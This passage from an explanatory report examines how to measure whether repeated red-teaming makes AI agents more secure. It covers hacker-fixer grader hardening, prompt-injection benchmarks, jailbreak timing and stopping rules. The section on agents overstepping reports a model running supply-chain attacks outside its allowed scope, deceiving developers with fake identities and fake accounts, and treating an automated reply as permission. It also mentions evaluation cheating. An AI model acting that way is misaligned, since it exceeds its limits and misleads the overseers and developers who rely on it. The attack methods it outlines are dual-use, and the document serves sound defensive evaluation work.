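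All the KernelBench tasks in the study use the same grader, so a repair found on one task can protect the rest. Zhong and colleagues tested the final version of the grader on a matrix multiplication task, using repairs from 13 other tasks and none from that task itself. One repair ran the agent's code in a separate process from the reference code, which blocked any attack that relied on one interfering with the other. Most Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests, so fewer repairs carry over.

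This suggests that fixes stop new attacks when many attacks depend on the same flaw and developers can remove it. Agent developers can sometimes do this in the code around the model, for instance by making a tool reject outside addresses. It is harder to know whether retraining has removed a shared flaw from the model itself.

The zero on KernelBench also depends on what the attacker knows. The attackers in that test couldn't read the grader's code. Zeng and colleagues later hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with their own version of the loop. Opus 5's attempts on those tasks never succeeded when it couldn't read the grader's code, but 81.1% succeeded when it could.

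### What hardening breaks

A grader can stop every attack by rejecting every submission, and the loop came close to producing a grader like that. The final KernelBench grader stopped every held-out attack, but it also rejected every honest solution by the two models that Zhong and colleagues used as testers, because a repair had blocked the standard way of submitting custom code. The loop's check on honest solutions didn't detect this because, for KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the solver with a stored reference solution that didn't use that method.

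Zhong and colleagues had a model relax the excessive restrictions. The grader then accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini and 92% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and still stopped all the attacks. The drop from 62% to 0% is for this corrected version.

The same correction showed that old weaknesses had returned. When Zhong and colleagues applied it to versions saved during the run, attacks that Gemini devised on its own succeeded 2% of the time at iteration 2, 61% at iteration 5 and 0% at iteration 8. Without the correction, the iteration 5 grader stopped all these attacks but also rejected all honest work. Its strictness had apparently hidden the loss of a useful defence, and a developer who tracked only the attack success rate would have missed that loss.

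Later repairs can also undo good ones. At iteration 11 the fixer corrected the problem with custom code, and the grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest attempts. The fixer then copied in shared repairs from other tasks, which overwrote the correction, and acceptance fell back to zero. Software developers prevent this by rerunning old tests after every change, and agent developers can do the same with saved attacks and a sample of ordinary tasks.

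The loss was smaller on Terminal Bench, where a language model did act as solver. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One repaired grader compared part of a calculation with a reference, which stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected valid solutions that used a slightly different method. The October study checked honest work more thoroughly, and the loss there was about two points.

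Agents can also lose usefulness by abandoning their tasks. In the PIPETTE study, Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before hardening and 15.5% after supervised training on the attacks RL-Hammer found. The drop makes its security result harder to interpret, because an agent that gives up on most legitimate tasks will probably carry out fewer malicious ones too.

Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but its reward didn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. The agent earned nothing if an attacker hijacked it or if it ignored the attack but failed to finish the user's task.

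He and colleagues addressed this with feedback on individual words. During training, they compared how likely the model was to produce each word when told to ignore the injection and when told to obey it. They rewarded words that fit the user's task and penalised those that fit the attacker's. They also trained the agent to check that every planned action served the user's request. After this training, Llama-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. But under adaptive attack, the share of user tasks completed by the larger Qwen3.6-27B fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

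An accurate attack report can also make a repair less likely to break the service. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues used AI agents to repair ten known vulnerabilities in a pharmacy's web application. Without an attacker, the agents blocked the attack but broke the service in up to 60% of cases. When an attacker reported exactly how it had broken in, they repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities without breaking the service in any case. Similarly, a developer who knows only that some email deceived the mail assistant might block every message containing a request, but knowing how the email did so would allow a narrower change.

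### When the gains carried over

The hacker-fixer studies show why a developer needs an attacker stronger than the one used for hardening. Zhong and colleagues also ran a basic version of their loop, in which the hacker couldn't read the grader's code and the fixers didn't share repairs. After two iterations the hacker found no more attacks, and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of the attacks it devised itself and 44% of the known ones. These were the same rates as against the original grader, so the last search had shown only that this hacker could find no more attacks.

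Access to the code made a weak hacker much more useful. In the full version, the hacker was still finding attacks when the run ended after 14 iterations, and Opus 4.7 could not break the result. Zeng and colleagues found the same advantage on Terminal Bench, where Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts against graders hardened by a hacker with access to the code and 91.2% against those hardened by a hacker without it. This supports OpenAI's argument that inside access helps its automated attacker prepare a model for attacks by outsiders.

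In these experiments, hardening helped against new attacks most reliably when it used varied techniques and the attacker searched again after each fix. Measuring how far the gains extended required a stronger attacker that was kept out of the hardening. The mail assistant's developer might reward testers for techniques that earlier rounds hadn't found, give them details of each new defence, and keep one capable team whose attacks are never used as training data. If that team's success rate falls along with the regular testers', the fixes are probably also working against attacks other than those that prompted them.

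None of these studies combined all three conditions on an agent that reads open content. Huang and colleagues repeated the search but kept the same attacker, and their target was a chatbot's guardrail. PIPETTE varied the attacks on agents but ran only one round. The two hacker-fixer studies repeated the search and used stronger attackers, but they hardened graders rather than agents. OpenAI has run several rounds on its own agents, but most of its published results come from its own automated attackers.

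## What a rising baseline across rounds shows

If hardening works, an agent's baseline should rise from round to round. But attack success rates from successive rounds are hard to compare, because hardening is rarely the only thing that has changed. By the third round, the mail assistant's testers know how it behaves and may have better tools. The developer may have added features, which give the testers new tasks to attack, or switched to a newer language model. If the success rate falls from 40% to 35%, the hardening may have worked well against much better attackers, or it may have had no effect and the testers picked harder tasks.

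### Three versions and three generations of attacker

Suppose the developer keeps all three versions of the assistant and tests each on the same 100 tasks against the attackers from every round. This table shows, with invented numbers, the share of tasks on which the attackers obtained a file within 200 emails.

| | Round 1 attackers | Round 2 attackers | Round 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
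| Version 2 | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Version 3 | 2% | 12% | 35% |

Testers can't forget what they have learned, so the results for earlier attackers on later versions come from replaying saved attacks. Later attackers search for new attacks on the older versions.

A developer who replays the round 1 attacks on each new version will report success rates of 40%, 10% and 2%, which makes the system look almost secure. If the developer instead reports how each round's attackers did against the version they were given, the rates are 40%, 35% and 35%, and the work seems to have stalled. If the round 3 attackers try all three versions, they succeed on 70%, 50% and 35% of tasks. Hardening has halved their success rate, but they still obtain a file in more than a third of tasks.

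The table also shows the attackers' progress separately from the developer's. Between rounds 1 and 2, better attackers raised the success rate against version 1 from 40% to 55%, and hardening brought the rate down to 35%. Between rounds 2 and 3, better attackers raised the rate by 15 points and hardening lowered it by the same amount.

The flat series of 40%, 35% and 35% is still useful because it shows the rate customers faced if they always had the latest version and were targeted by the attackers of that time. They were hardly safer after three rounds, but without the hardening the rate would now be 70%.

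Developers should therefore keep old versions, including their instructions, filters and tools as well as their models, and run new attackers against them. A small company may lose access to a model when the supplier retires it. Testers should ideally not know which version they are attacking, since they might try harder against the newest. If they start breaking version 1 on every task, the developer can no longer use it to tell whether attackers are improving, and needs a later version or a smaller email budget as the reference.

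Success rates can also hide a change in effort. Suppose attackers broke 35% of tasks within 200 emails per task in both round 2 and round 3, but reached a quarter of the tasks within 12 emails each against version 2 and needed 140 against version 3. A thief who gives up after 20 emails would do much worse against version 3. Testers should report how many emails the first success on each task took, and record the tasks they never broke as "more than 200" instead of leaving them out.

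### A 40-fold rise in expert time

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares how long expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading AI systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The testers needed about 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

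The tests covered requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and did not involve hijacked agents. AISI saw much less progress in other areas and has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

The ratio of 40 also depends on what was already public. In the 10-minute case, the testers found and applied a known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering it. For the later system, they had to invent a new technique, which took 7 hours. If someone had already published a working technique, the testers might have needed only minutes.

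At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to $1,400, which is still small in absolute terms. AISI expects a novice to take far longer, which matters if novices are the main worry.

AISI credits several changes for the improvement, including safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work on finding and repairing universal jailbreaks. Repeated rounds may therefore have contributed, but two measurements aren't enough to tell how much, especially since the systems may come from different developers. Newer models also aren't automatically harder to attack. Using attacks from the 2025 agent competition, AISI found that a model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them.

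In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is a new generation of attack, so the 7 hours may no longer be a fair estimate of how long such a jailbreak takes. To update the comparison, AISI would have to run the new technique on both old systems.

### A competition that keeps changing

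The contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models has become a series. Gray Swan, the security company that runs it, has held editions in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its first model. Much of the contest has changed, so comparing editions may not be a good way to track progress, even though the organiser is the same.

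Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that entrants mostly attacked chatbots when Gray Swan opened its platform in September 2024. They could often jailbreak Chinese open models within minutes, and clever entrants could usually jailbreak the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Entrants now attack agents in simulated workplaces, which takes more technical skill to set up. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says that fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

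In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the platform with IPI Black, its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes and added new scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan (2025) had awarded $171,800 in the spring 2025 agent contest. Entrants in IPI Black attack agents in software that companies deploy, and Fredrikson says every model on the public platform has its guardrails on. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, the organisers had asked companies to switch off extra filters.

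Gray Swan does not seem to have published results from IPI Black by early December. If the success rate turns out lower than in the spring, the agents may have improved, but the filters and the smaller pool of skilled entrants could also explain it. Bigger prizes tend to raise the rate. Gray Swan could separate these effects by including one unchanged older agent in every edition. In 2025 it hid the models' names from entrants, so it could add the older agent without telling them.

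### Prompt-injection figures in system cards

Anthropic has reported prompt-injection results in many system cards. For a while, its external benchmark was Agent Red Teaming, from Gray Swan and AISI. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and still close to zero after 100.

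By then, Claude models had nearly saturated the benchmark, and Anthropic replaced it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes the successor as a set of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic also ran the new benchmark on older models, as recommended in the invented table. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

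| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is therefore a real improvement against the same attacks. But these attacks don't adapt to the model, and Anthropic helped develop the benchmark, so a buyer might ask whether the training included similar attacks.

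Results from the tests with adaptive attackers are harder to compare over time. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts on a coding agent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the July tests of Opus 5, attackers succeeded on 13 of 40 coding tasks. The test more likely became harder than Anthropic's coding agents became less secure. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its contests, so Shade has probably improved as the contests have gone on. Anthropic could check by running the July attacker on Opus 4.6.

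In the computer-use tests, by contrast, attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.6. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 tasks out of 14. The Opus 5 test also had 14 tasks, and attackers broke only one. If the tasks and the attacker stayed the same, this is a large gain.

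A model can outperform its predecessors on one test but not on another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

VentureBeat reports a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 scenarios, but that result is for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. Part of the difference may come from the safeguards rather than the new model.

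In its post about the browser agent, Anthropic separated the two by running one automated attacker, which combined techniques already known to work, against four models with different safeguards. Each model's rate is a share of the attacks it encountered.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
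| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The attacker's success rate was no lower against Sonnet 4.5 than against Sonnet 4, while the improved safeguards cut it by at least 80% for every model. The old safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance with two or three thousand attempts per condition. Someone who saw only the 10.7% rate for Sonnet 4 with old safeguards and the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 with improved ones might have credited the new model with most of the gain.

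### OpenAI's sixfold gain and an outside test

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the success rate of injections in OpenAI's own tests fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 3.8% of the stronger ones still worked. Yet on the benchmark Anthropic used, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, despite the sixfold reduction in failures OpenAI had found on its own benchmark.

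Both results can be accurate. The sixfold figure is for direct injections, while the outside benchmark tests indirect ones. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its best model from four months earlier, which may not have been GPT-5.5. And GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The outside result is a reason to doubt that the full sixfold gain carries over to attacks from other sources.

The levels may conflict less than they seem to. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests for indirect injection. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds at least once about 37% of the time, so a score of 97% is compatible with the outside benchmark's 20%.

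New models can look almost completely secure when tested with old attacks. Reflection tested 11 models with one fixed attack, in which material the agent reads contains a message posing as the user. The attack worked in 17.9% of 949 trials against DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none against its successor, V4.1 Flash. It worked in 3.1% of trials against Reflection's model, Beam, or 0.3% with a short added instruction. But when Gray Swan's Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, it found at least one successful attack on Beam in most scenarios.

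The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In August 2026 the security company Alice published *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), which tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 hostile scenarios. Every model failed in most of them. A buyer who had seen only the 2.0% for Opus 5 a few weeks earlier would have had a very different impression of leading models. Alice sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a hard test, just as developers have an interest in an easy one.

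In December, Gray Swan published injection results on its own risk tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the best rates over 15 attacks as 2.3% and 2.5%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, with Claude models close behind. The worst was 94.3%, for an Nvidia model. Opus 5 had scored 2.0% in July, which would have ranked first in December. Either Gray Swan left Opus 5 out or the test had changed, so even two similar tests from one company can't necessarily be treated as a series.

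### How the baseline can fall

An unchanged system can become less secure because attackers improve. AISI's hardest hacking test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all its attempts to break in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168.

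AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as expecting the network to hold "for a lot longer". The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Zero Energy is also a network, not an agent. But a tester who had stopped after GPT-5.6 Sol failed would have had an out-of-date result within one model generation, and the same could happen to someone testing the mail assistant.

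New tools and permissions can undo earlier gains too. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a new OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown software flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. Separate tests of the software and the model could have missed this attack.

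Suppose the mail assistant's developer adds a tool that opens web pages. A hijacked assistant might then leak private data by including it in the address of a page it opens, without using the sending tool. The earlier finding about the sending tool would remain true, but it would no longer mean that nothing can leave the company without the employee's approval. Widening a permission can have the same effect, such as letting the assistant email regular contacts without asking the employee.

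Replacing the model may improve some kinds of resistance and weaken others. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Those requests came from users, so the result doesn't directly measure resistance to hijacking, but it shows why developers should rerun every kind of test after an update.

### When the agent oversteps on its own

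An agent's own conduct can get worse even as it becomes better at resisting attacks. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested how OpenAI models behave when nobody is attacking them. It gave the models a simulated security test with a limited scope and recorded what they did outside that scope.

GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local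 systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, and no real systems were involved. It considers the main limitation to be that the models may have recognised the simulation and therefore behaved differently. Greater ability may also explain part of the rise, since a model that can't complete a supply-chain attack will score zero even if it attempts one.

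OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, reports that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. An average over many tests can improve while one dangerous behaviour becomes more common, so both findings can be true. In Gray Swan's December results, the later GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate of cheating on evaluations, at 0.8%, but cheating to get a high score is a different failure from attacking strangers' software.

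According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who tracked only resistance to attack would therefore have recorded a rising baseline and missed AISI's finding. Developers need to track a model's conduct separately. Even a record with no observed failures would have limits. Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

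### Progress without a known distance

If the newest attackers succeed on 70% of version 1's tasks and 35% of version 3's, the developer can fairly claim progress against those attackers, on those tasks and within that budget. With 100 tasks per version, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The developer can't tell from the rates of 70%, 50% and 35% how far the assistant still is from being secure, or whether a few more rounds would bring the rate close to zero. The round 4 attackers may raise the rate against version 3 to 50% before the developer has changed anything, and nobody knows how good attackers will eventually become. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy failed even though its staff had built the network and tested many models.

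Estimates of remaining weaknesses don't establish how far a system still is from being secure either. They depend on the assumption that future attackers will search much as past testers did, and a new technique such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking may break that assumption.

### When failed rounds justify stopping

Developers need a rule for when to hold back a release, as well as one for when to stop testing. Cisco has proposed holding a model for review if the attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points for the most effective kinds of attack. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models and ranked them differently depending on whether attackers sent one message or held a conversation. A developer should therefore apply the rule to both single-message and conversational attacks.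 Three points is also too loose for an agent with a low rate, since an increase from 0.5% to 3% would pass even though attacks would succeed six times as often. For such agents, a limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old one would work better.

Stopping at the first round without a successful attack is a poor rule. If attackers can break 1.2% of the mail assistant's tasks, a round of 100 tasks will have no successful attacks about 30% of the time. Even if the developer's fixes did nothing, there would be about an 83% chance of at least one such round in the first five.

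If the developer instead requires three clean rounds in a row on an unchanged version, such an assistant has only about a 3% chance of passing on any one try. The count has to restart after every fix, because each fix creates a new version. The developer should also choose the number of rounds in advance, or they will be tempted to stop whenever the results look good.

The testers' failure to break a new version is informative only if they are good enough. The developer can check this by mixing in tasks on an older version. If the testers still break version 1 most of the time but never break the new version, that is evidence that the new version is harder to break. If they break neither, they may be tired or unskilled. As in the hacker-fixer experiments, at least one strong attacker should have taken no part in the hardening.

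A clean round gives the developer information but doesn't make the assistant safer, so another round is worth paying for only if it might reveal something to fix. Suppose that before any testing, every attack success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely. After 300 clean tasks, the chance that another 100 will produce at least one successful attack is 100/401, or about 25%. If testing those 100 tasks costs $20,000, each such discovery would cost about $80,000 on average. That is worthwhile if the weakness would let a thief take files worth $1,000 from each of 100 customers, but not if it would affect only ten. A developer with good reason to expect a very low rate from the start would put the chance of a discovery below 25% and could stop sooner.

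This justifies pausing work on one version. As with the specimen certificate, the pause should end on a fixed date, or sooner if the assistant changes in any way or a new kind of attack is published.
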